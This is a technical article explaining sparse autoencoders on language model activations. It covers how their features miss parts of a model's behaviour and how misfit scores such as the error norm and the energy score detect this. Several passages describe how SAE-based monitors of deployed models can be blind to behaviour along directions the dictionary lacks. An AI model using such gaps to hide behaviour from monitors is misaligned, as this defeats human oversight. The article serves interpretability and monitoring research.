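# Detecting When Sparse Autoencoder Features Fail to Represent a Language Model's Behaviour

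## What sparse autoencoder features are and what it means for them to miss a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a large language model, which consists of long vectors of numbers with no evident meaning. The SAE rewrites each vector as a short list of features, many of which people can label with a concept, such as text in Portuguese, a tax filing or a cat. Researchers use features to explain why a model produced an output, and some propose using them to monitor deployed models.

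The rewriting almost always loses something. When the model's output depended on the lost part, the features describe something other than what the model did. Otherwise, the list of features remains a fair account of the output. Telling these cases apart is still an open problem. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's open collection of SAEs, that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. The open problems they list include quantifying what SAEs miss and how much the loss matters in practice.

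### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation runs through a series of layers, and after each layer the model has a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of these activations contains 4,096 numbers.

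Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how information travels between layers. Each layer reads the residual stream through a linear projection and adds its output to it, so at any point the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This is why it makes sense to try to split an activation back into parts. A part influences the output if later layers read its direction, so even a part with a small magnitude can have a large influence.

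Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives superposition as the likely reason, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. SAEs are an attempt to recover those combinations.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

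An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into a list $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ feature activations, and the decoder turns that list back into a vector of $n$ numbers:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. Each feature has one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in activation space, and the full set of directions is the feature dictionary. The non-negative number $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this activation. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. $M$ is much larger than $n$, but the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero. The number of nonzero entries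 is the active feature count, or L0. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million features and were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active features per activation.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. A higher $\lambda$ results in fewer features and worse reconstructions.

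An SAE can have low reconstruction error without being useful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a degenerate case in which an infinitely wide SAE gives every possible activation its own feature. It reconstructs perfectly with one active feature at a time, but we learn nothing from it.

The loss also does not include the language model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made this their main criticism of standard SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, arguing that how much a feature reduces squared error may have little to do with how much it matters to the model's behaviour.

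### How ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU choose the active features

SAE variants differ mainly in $\sigma$. Suppose the encoder computes raw scores of 2.0, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.7 for four features, and $\sigma$ then determines which of them are on.

Early SAEs used the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which removes only the negative score and leaves three features active. To reduce the number of active features, training adds an L1 penalty, $S(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_i f_i$. This pushes every feature activation towards zero, including the 2.0 that presumably reflects something real. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty with a toy model. The raw score of an absent feature is often slightly positive, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them, but it also lowers the scores of features that are present, so the SAE systematically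 underestimates those features.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the 2.0 and doesn't shrink it. Gao and colleagues could drop the sparsity penalty because $k$ directly sets the number of nonzero scores.

JumpReLU, the variant that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

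With thresholds of 0.5, again only the 2.0 survives, and its value is unchanged. The penalty is now the number of active features, $\lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$. Because this number changes in jumps, ordinary gradient training has no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of the average loss from the raw scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

The choice of SAE variant limits what researchers can measure later. A TopK SAE activates $k$ features for every input, so the number of active features cannot rise when an input is hard to describe, as it can in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK feature can also drop out because other features' scores rose, even if its own score did not change. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that, as a result, some TopK features that look interpretable on their strongest examples drop out when a text is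 reworded without changing its meaning. These losses are concentrated in rare features whose scores lie near the cutoff. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a study of GPT-4o activations, replaced TopK with a JumpReLU threshold after training, which allowed each feature to be computed independently of the rest.

### A three-number example

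The reconstruction error is the vector $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and its length is the error norm. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) showed that this error is not just noise. How much damage it does depends on which parts of the activation the rest of the model uses.

Suppose a model's activation is $(3, 4, 1)$ and its output is the sum of the first and third coordinates, $3 + 1 = 4$. The SAE's dictionary has two feature directions, along the first and second axes. Its feature activations are 3 and 4, so it reconstructs the activation as $(3, 4, 0)$. The squared length of the activation is $9 + 16 + 1 = 26$ and the squared length of the error is 1, so the reconstruction loses only 1/26, or 3.8%, of the squared length. But the output computed from the reconstruction is 3 instead of 4, a loss of a quarter. The percentage error is low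 mainly because the SAE reconstructs the second coordinate, which is the largest but has no effect on the output.

A dictionary can also reconstruct an activation poorly and still preserve the output. One with only the first and third axes would return $(3, 0, 1)$, losing 16/26 of the squared length (62%) and none of the output. Braun and colleagues found a milder version of this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, when they trained some SAEs to preserve the model's output distribution instead of its activations. One such SAE needed an average of 27.5 active features, compared with 69.4 for a standard SAE that did about equal damage to the model's predictions, but it reproduced the activations of later layers much worse. They warn that the model may then reach a similar output through different internal computations, so a preserved output does not by itself prove that the SAE describes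 the model faithfully.

Real activations can be far more lopsided than $(3, 4, 1)$. In many models a few coordinates take enormous values, known as massive activations, and nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the usual error score accordingly. The score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

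$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero, and the tiny weight $1 - w_1$ shrinks the remaining error. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This case is extreme, since for Gemma Scope 2 the error outside the dominant direction was only about 2.1 times the reported figure. The 33% also doesn't measure how much behaviour was lost, because that depends on what the later layers use.

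No universal threshold on reconstruction error guarantees that every linearly readable quantity is preserved equally well. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that error and sparsity together do not determine which information survives. The proof constructs two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional data with equal squared error and equal numbers of active features. Each damages a different coordinate, so each preserves a quantity that the other distorts. The result concerns linear readouts fitted afresh to each reconstruction and does not cover how the language model's own fixed layers would respond.

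Steering means changing the activation $\mathbf{x}$ while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$: $\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. In the example, adding 2 along the first axis raises the output from 4 to 6, and adding 2 along the second leaves it at 4. Adding 2 along the third axis also raises the output to 6, but the two feature activations stay at 3 and 4 because the dictionary has no feature along that axis.

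Detecting a concept and steering with it are different abilities in real SAEs as well. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents search dictionaries of 131,072 features for the one that best matched a given concept. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating texts with the concept from texts without it, while features chosen by experts scored 98.9. On steering, the highest agent score was 31.5, while the experts' features scored 57.8.

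A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train directly on a model's activations, without using an SAE. A probe that checks whether the third coordinate is above 0.5 works perfectly on $(3, 4, 1)$, because the activation contains that information, but it cannot work on the SAE's reconstructions, where that coordinate is always zero.

### Unusual input, poor feature fit, wrong answer

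Discussions of SAE scores often confuse three questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the features describe what the model did, and whether the model's answer is correct. The example shows how the answers to these questions can differ.

Suppose the third coordinate is close to 1 on all the text the model trained on. Then $(3, 4, 1)$ is an ordinary activation, yet the features miss a quarter of the output every time. The activation $(30, 40, 0)$ is very unusual because it is ten times as large as anything the model normally produces, but the two features describe it without error.

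Whether a model's answer is correct depends on the task, not on whether the features account for it. Take a model that answers 4 when recomputing its output from the features gives 3. If the right answer is 4, the model is right and the features fail to account for its answer. If the right answer is 3, the model is wrong, and anyone who looked only at the recomputed output would miss the error.

An unusual input is commonly called out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard procedure for detecting one, which is to compute a score for the input and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. The model's training set defines what counts as normal. An SAE complicates this because it has its own training set. A chat transcript may be ordinary input for the language model but out-of-distribution for an SAE trained only on web text. This is one reason McDougall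 and colleagues trained their SAEs further on conversations before applying them to chat models.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that even methods built to detect unusual inputs mostly measure something else. Some measure whether the input produces an atypical internal representation, and others measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them. In one demonstration, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to represent what separates dogs from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a standard score based on distance in the model's internal representation reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case, here a dog, above a random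 negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

Those were image classifiers trained on labels, and the figure does not carry over to SAEs on language models, though the reasoning does. If an unusual text produces a familiar activation, the SAE will reconstruct that activation well. Only experiments can show whether unusual inputs, poor reconstruction and wrong answers nevertheless tend to occur together.

For someone who monitors a model through its features, the question of fit comes first. Suppose the monitor is meant to catch a behaviour that runs along the third axis. If it raises no alarm, the behaviour may be absent, or the dictionary may have no feature for it. Checking whether the input is unusual does not help, because the activation is ordinary. Checking the answer does not help either if the worry is how the model arrived at it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that the leftover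 vector is invisible to any manipulation of features. The paper takes one minus the error norm divided by the activation's length as a bound on what feature analysis can establish. This bound is a useful warning, but the share of behaviour lost can be larger than the relative error norm. In the example, the relative error norm is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 20%, and the output lost 25%.

A more ordinary failure, tracking too few features, can look the same as a gap in the dictionary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks one feature to detect when a model is about to predict the name "Mary". It would miss every case in which the model arrives at "Mary" through other features. Tracking more features can fix this, but it can't fix a dictionary that lacks the relevant direction. A linear probe on the full activation would avoid the dictionary's gaps, but only for behaviours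 that someone thought of in advance and could collect examples of. Features are appealing largely because they might reveal behaviours outside that set.

A misfit score is any number meant to rise when the features represent the model's processing poorly. Researchers can get one in four ways. Single-pass scores are computed from one run of the model and the SAE. Examples are the error norm, the active feature count, and the energy score in *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), which combines error and surprising features. A substitution test runs the model with the reconstruction in place of the true activation and compares the outputs, 3 against 4 in the example. Error tracing keeps the leftover vector in the calculation as a separate element, called an error node, and calculates how much of one output passes through it, 1 part in 4 in the example. Steering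 tests change the activation by a known amount and check whether the output and the feature activations respond as expected from the feature description.

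## What the features leave out, and why larger dictionaries do not remove it

The obvious remedy for a dictionary that misses something is a larger dictionary, and up to a point it works. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls along a power law as SAEs get wider, but the curve that fits best includes a constant that width does not reduce. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the result for a dictionary of $M$ features:

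$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

On this curve, widening the SAE from 16,000 features to a million lowers the unexplained variance from about 31% to 22%, and it stays above 18.6% at any width. That floor is an extrapolation past the widest SAE in the fit, so it isn't a proven limit for other methods.

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations have a component with too little structure for sparse features to capture. To check, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise of the same dimension. The survey reports that the width-dependent error scales with dictionary width to the power of roughly −0.04 for noise and −0.26 for GPT-2 small. A tenfold wider dictionary therefore removes about 9% of that error on noise and about 45% on GPT-2 small. If part of an activation behaves like noise, extra features will barely reduce the error on it.

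### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to find out what SAEs fail to reconstruct. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

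One regression predicts the squared error norm from the activation. It explained 70% to 95% of the variance, depending on the SAE, though the fit was weaker in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, the number of active features or the activation norm, did significantly worse, except that token identity did better than the activation in the first few layers.

A linear formula can predict the squared length of the SAE's error. Suppose the SAE lacks two features at right angles to each other and to everything it has learned. When present, the first always has strength 3 and the second always has strength 4. A probe that weights the two directions by 3 and 4 outputs $3 \times 3 = 9$ when only the first is present and $9 + 16 = 25$ when both are, which are exactly the squared lengths of the error. With many features that overlap slightly and vary in strength,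 the formula is only approximate. We would therefore expect a good fit if the error consisted largely of ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned.

A separate regression predicts the whole error vector. Its $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for SAEs with more features or more active features. This $R^2$ is averaged over coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the average need not equal the share of the total error that the regression explains, because a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot.

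The predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression had only been correcting this uniform underestimate, the similarity would have been near 1.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used the vector regression to split the error in two. If $B$ is the best-fitting matrix (leaving out the constant term), then

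$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} - B\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Nonlinear error is the part of the autoencoder's error that a linear regression on the activation fails to predict. The name describes the regression rather than the model, so this error need not contain any nonlinear concept.

The two parts behave somewhat differently. The norm of the nonlinear error is harder to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, chosen because its two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These gaps are small and come from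 a single starting SAE, so they suggest that the two parts differ in composition but don't show that they divide cleanly. Like linear error, nonlinear error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the width of the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude. In the other layers they examined it fell somewhat. To explain the flat part, they model the error as a sum of three terms:

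$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i > m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i + \text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$$

The SAE has learned the model's $m$ most common features, and the sum covers the rest. $\text{Dense}(\mathbf{x})$ is any part of the activation that a sparse set of directions can't express. $\text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$ is the SAE's error in representing the features it has learned, such as a direction that is slightly off or a strength that is too low.

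Widening the dictionary reduces only the error from missing features. These features are linear in the activation, so the regression captures much of their contribution, which counts as linear error. The SAE's own inaccuracies come from a nonlinear encoder, so the regression mostly fails to capture them. On this account, the nonlinear error stays flat as the dictionary grows because a wider SAE makes about as many mistakes with the features it has. The fitted floor for total error is also higher than the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain at any width. Dense structure is the natural candidate for this remaining error.

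To test the account, Engels and colleagues fed an SAE its own reconstructions, whose true features they knew, and added noise before or after the SAE to imitate the dense and introduced terms. Their estimates of the two terms had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. But the method failed on sparse sums of random vectors, so it depends on structure in real SAE features that random vectors lack.

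### Hard tokens stay hard

The floor also shows up token by token, with larger SAEs mostly doing badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs of different widths and multiplied the smaller one's squared error on each token by a single constant. The result predicted the larger one's error well, though less well the further apart the widths were.

When the error norm is used as a misfit score, part of the score therefore reflects the type of token rather than a new failure. Suppose one token in its context normally has an error norm of 10 and today has 11, while another normally has 3 and today has 8. A threshold of 9 flags the first but not the second, although the second is the one where something has changed. Checking against a wider SAE wouldn't help much, since it would tend to flag the same token.

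A natural correction is to subtract the error that the norm regression predicts and score only what remains. Engels and colleagues did not build such a detector, so we can only guess how well it would work. Subtracting each word's average past error would be simpler but would correct less, because the word alone predicts the error poorly beyond the first few layers.

However, the correction hides permanent gaps, such as the missing third axis in the three-number example, because the error they cause is normal. A corrected score is better for detecting change, while the raw score is better for finding places where the features never fit.

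### Rare features

The simplest reason for a missing feature is that the concept is rare. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as dividing a fixed number of features among the model's concepts. If each concept is one direction, leaving one out adds error in proportion to how often it occurs, so an SAE with $N$ features does best by learning the $N$ most frequent concepts. If the $i$-th most frequent concept occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the remaining error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the error takes four times as many features.

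A model can produce facts that even a very large dictionary has no features for. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Nobody knows all the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. The most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct target for the number of active features. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

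Rarity cannot fully explain the missing features. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still found almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a batch of activations instead of to each one. It matched only 3 of 3,200 features. The dictionary was large enough and there was plenty of data, so the failure came from training.

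A wider dictionary adds some new concepts, but it also divides existing features into narrower ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The features unlike any in the smaller SAE cut its squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had been missing some information. But dividing features can lower the training loss even when the data has no narrower features to find. In an artificial case from Makelov and colleagues, the data had only two true features, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

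### Concepts absent from the SAE's training data

An SAE may miss a concept that is common in the text a model processes because the SAE was trained on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) left an existing SAE unchanged and trained a small second one to predict the first one's error on specialised text. The second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active at a time. The table gives the share of variance explained before and after they added the second SAE's output to the original reconstruction.

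| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 67.2% | 67.1–67.6% |

The Russian result for Qwen is the clearest. The original SAE, trained on educational web text, left more than half the variance in Russian text unexplained. Adding about a thousand new features reduced the unexplained share to the level for general text. Qwen evidently had directions for Russian that the SAE had not learned because its training text did not require them. On such text, a high error score correctly indicates that the features are inadequate.

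O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of only medical questions and answers. On layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose ones, and a linear regression could predict less of their error. This fits the account of Engels and colleagues, in which the linearly predictable part of the error consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned.

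The gap that matters for safety monitoring may be a missing behaviour rather than a missing subject. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs trained on the kind of text used for pretraining had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

### Representations that are not single directions

A single direction doesn't represent some concepts well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie in order around a closed loop, with Sunday next to Monday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations from one day's position towards the next. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the loop's shape affects the model's behaviour.

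They then trained SAEs of five designs on the model and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The SAEs covered each curved shape with many partly redundant features, each active on a stretch of it, although a few features could in principle span the whole shape. Among the features for calendar years, most SAEs had some for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade. The reconstruction preserved the shape, but no single feature described it. This kind of misfit can leave the error norm low and still mislead someone who reads the features one at a time.

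Curved concepts could also use up the dictionary's features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, an SAE may gain more by covering a common curve more finely than by learning a rare concept. In one simulation with one such curve, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs do this. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra features ran out early, and real concepts may well resemble these shapes.

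Other structure in the activations isn't sparse. Some SAE features are active on a large share of tokens, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested whether they are an accident of training. It removed the directions of those features from activations in Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer such features, whereas removing an equal number of sparse features had no comparable effect. The dense structure is therefore present in the model's activations, not created by SAE training. Representing it incurs the sparsity penalty on nearly every token, so an SAE can sometimes reach a lower training loss by leaving some of it in the error.

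SAEs also process each token's activation separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that a token's activation correlates strongly with those of recent tokens, and that a method built to use this correlation captures structure that SAEs miss.

### Faults of the encoder and of sparsity

Sometimes the dictionary contains the right directions but the encoder selects the wrong ones. Finding the best sparse combination for an activation is an optimisation problem. Older methods solve it separately for each input, while an SAE's encoder makes one quick calculation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision to save computation. This loss of precision is called the amortisation gap, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that it can be nonzero even when the same dictionary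 allows a better sparse code.

Engels and colleagues measured how much the encoder contributes to the error by keeping the Gemma dictionaries and replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search called gradient pursuit. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error barely changed. A better encoder would help, but it would not remove the error that remains in larger dictionaries.

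The sparsity penalty causes a different fault, absorption, which leaves no reconstruction error. An SAE might have one feature for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" begins with S, an accurate SAE turns on both features for that word, with a penalty of 2 if each has strength 1. The SAE can instead add the S direction to the "short" feature and leave the S feature off, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.

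*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports this case from work by Chanin and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B. Their S feature did not activate on "short", and removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Someone monitoring the S feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter, and the error norm would not reveal the mistake. Average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary width, although the measurements cover only first-letter spelling.

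### Traces of fine-tuning data in the error

The error can also hold information that someone wants to find or remove. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) studies membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The study split each activation into its reconstruction and its error, and trained detectors on each part to recognise documents used in fine-tuning. In controlled experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, detection was weaker on the reconstruction, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal.

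Detectors did better on the SAE's error than on its reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six architecture families. Differences in activation norm, text length or word choice did not explain this pattern, and a test with shuffled labels did not reproduce it. Fine-tuning on particular documents could plausibly create directions that an SAE trained on broad text would lack, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause.

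A detector may find a trace that the model's later layers don't use, but the trace is a privacy problem either way. A developer could suppress every feature linked to a document, check the features to confirm that this worked, and still leave evidence of the document in the part of the activation that the features don't capture.

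## Scores from a single pass: reconstruction error and unusual feature use

The misfit scores that take the least compute need one run of the language model and one of the SAE. They measure how much of an activation the SAE fails to reconstruct, how many features it uses, or how rare those features are. None of them uses the model's output, so they can flag a prompt before the model starts to answer.

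This approach predates SAEs on language models. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes detectors based on the assumption that any normal example can be rebuilt from a few basic patterns, while an anomaly is harder to rebuild and needs many patterns at once. For an SAE, this implies that an anomalous input should produce a large error norm, many active features, or both.

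### Error norm and active feature count

The error norm is the simplest score, but it is hard to compare across tokens and models. Some tokens always have large errors, and massive activations along one direction can make almost any error look small by comparison. Delisle and Tan removed that direction from the activations before training their SAEs and added it back to the output. For an existing SAE, leaving the direction out when calculating the lengths of the error and the activation would be an alternative that needs no retraining.

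The number of active features can serve as a score only if the SAE can vary it, which rules out TopK SAEs. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which have no fixed limit on how many features can be active.

Even when the number of active features can vary, it may fall on text that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Koriagin and colleagues trained an SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B with a limit of 50 active features on average, then replaced the limit with fixed thresholds so that the count could differ between texts. The count averaged 50 on general web text, 57 on Russian, 56 on UN debates and 47 on chemistry. Chemistry therefore looked the most ordinary of the four, although the SAE explained only 57% of its variance, compared with 72% for web text. The UN debates activated almost as many features as Russian, but the SAE reconstructed them nearly as well as web text.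 For Llama 3.1 8B, the count stayed between 52 and 55 on all four kinds of text, while the explained variance ranged from 55% to 67%.

This makes sense if the dictionary lacks the relevant directions. Content along a missing direction, like the third axis in the three-number example, adds error without activating any features. The number of active features rises only when the unfamiliar content overlaps enough with existing features to activate them.

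### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues' energy score combines the reconstruction error with the rarity of the active features. They reason that an input is unlikely under the training data if it takes many bits to describe, either because it needs many rare features or because the features leave a large error.

The rarity part follows from a short calculation. Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of the training activations, and treat the features as independent. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. The negative log probability of the whole pattern is

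$$-\log P(\mathbf{b}) = \sum_i b_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} \;-\; \sum_i \log(1-p_i)$$

The second sum is the same for every input, so it can't help to tell inputs apart and we can drop it. Replacing $b_i$ with the feature's strength $f_i$ and adding the squared error, divided by its median $s$ on the SAE's training data, gives the energy score:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

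Suppose the squared error is 3.0 and the median is 2.0. One feature has strength 0.5 and was active on 10% of training activations, and another has strength 0.2 and was active on 0.1%. With natural logarithms,

$$F = \frac{3.0}{2.0} + 0.5\log 9 + 0.2\log 999 = 1.50 + 1.10 + 1.38 = 3.98$$

The rare feature contributes more than the common one despite being less than half as strong.

The score is no longer a true code length because it uses strengths instead of ones and zeros. If both features were twice as strong, the energy would rise to 6.46 with the same features active and the same error. A feature that is active more than half the time has a negative weight, because $(1-p_i)/p_i$ is then below 1. Adding a feature with a rate of 80% and a strength of 2 to the example would lower the energy from 3.98 to 1.21. Real SAEs have such features, so an input that activates them unusually strongly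 can look more normal than it is. A feature that was never active on the training data has an infinite weight, so the score needs a minimum rate.

The bigger difficulty for detecting misfit is that the first term rises when the features describe the activation badly, but the second can rise even when they describe it perfectly, just because the input is rare. An activation with no error and one feature of strength 2 and rate 0.1% has an energy of 13.8. Another with ten times the median error and only the common feature from the example has an energy of 11.1, although its description is far worse. Someone who wants to know whether to trust the features should look at the two terms separately.

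### Detecting typos and unfamiliar styles

It is hard to find text that is certainly unlike anything a large language model has seen. Suresh and colleagues got around this by training their own small model, an eight-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They trained it on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they assumed contain essentially no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text split into tokens. They trained the SAEs on the same stories.

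They then chose a share of the words and put one typo in each by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation. None of these edits changes the length of the text. They used 50 stories and 50 random typo placements for each share.

With a typo in every word, the model's layer 6 activations used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. This figure counts the distinct features active anywhere in the story, whereas L0 counts the features active on one token. Ten tokens that each have an L0 of 20 could use 20 distinct features in total if they all use the same ones, or 200 if they share none. The increase could therefore come from typos making the text more varied, without any single activation becoming harder to describe.

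The mean energy was 527.9 on clean children's stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words, a rise of about 8%. Differences in style had effects of a similar size. Shakespeare averaged 600.4, higher than the stories with typos, and more modern poetry averaged 558.0. If we take the formula literally, energies this large must come mostly from the feature term, because dividing by the median makes the error term about 1 for a typical training activation.

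SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different features, so a score that depends on particular features could have varied from one SAE to another. Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three newly initialised SAEs and got nearly identical energy distributions.

Suresh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B with a public SAE on layer 19. Mean energy rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of words, and the two distributions overlapped more than for the small model. They attributed this to Llama's much broader training data, which probably contained many typos. On questions from a version of the MMLU knowledge test designed to avoid contamination, typos in 75% of words raised Llama's feature count by about 10%.

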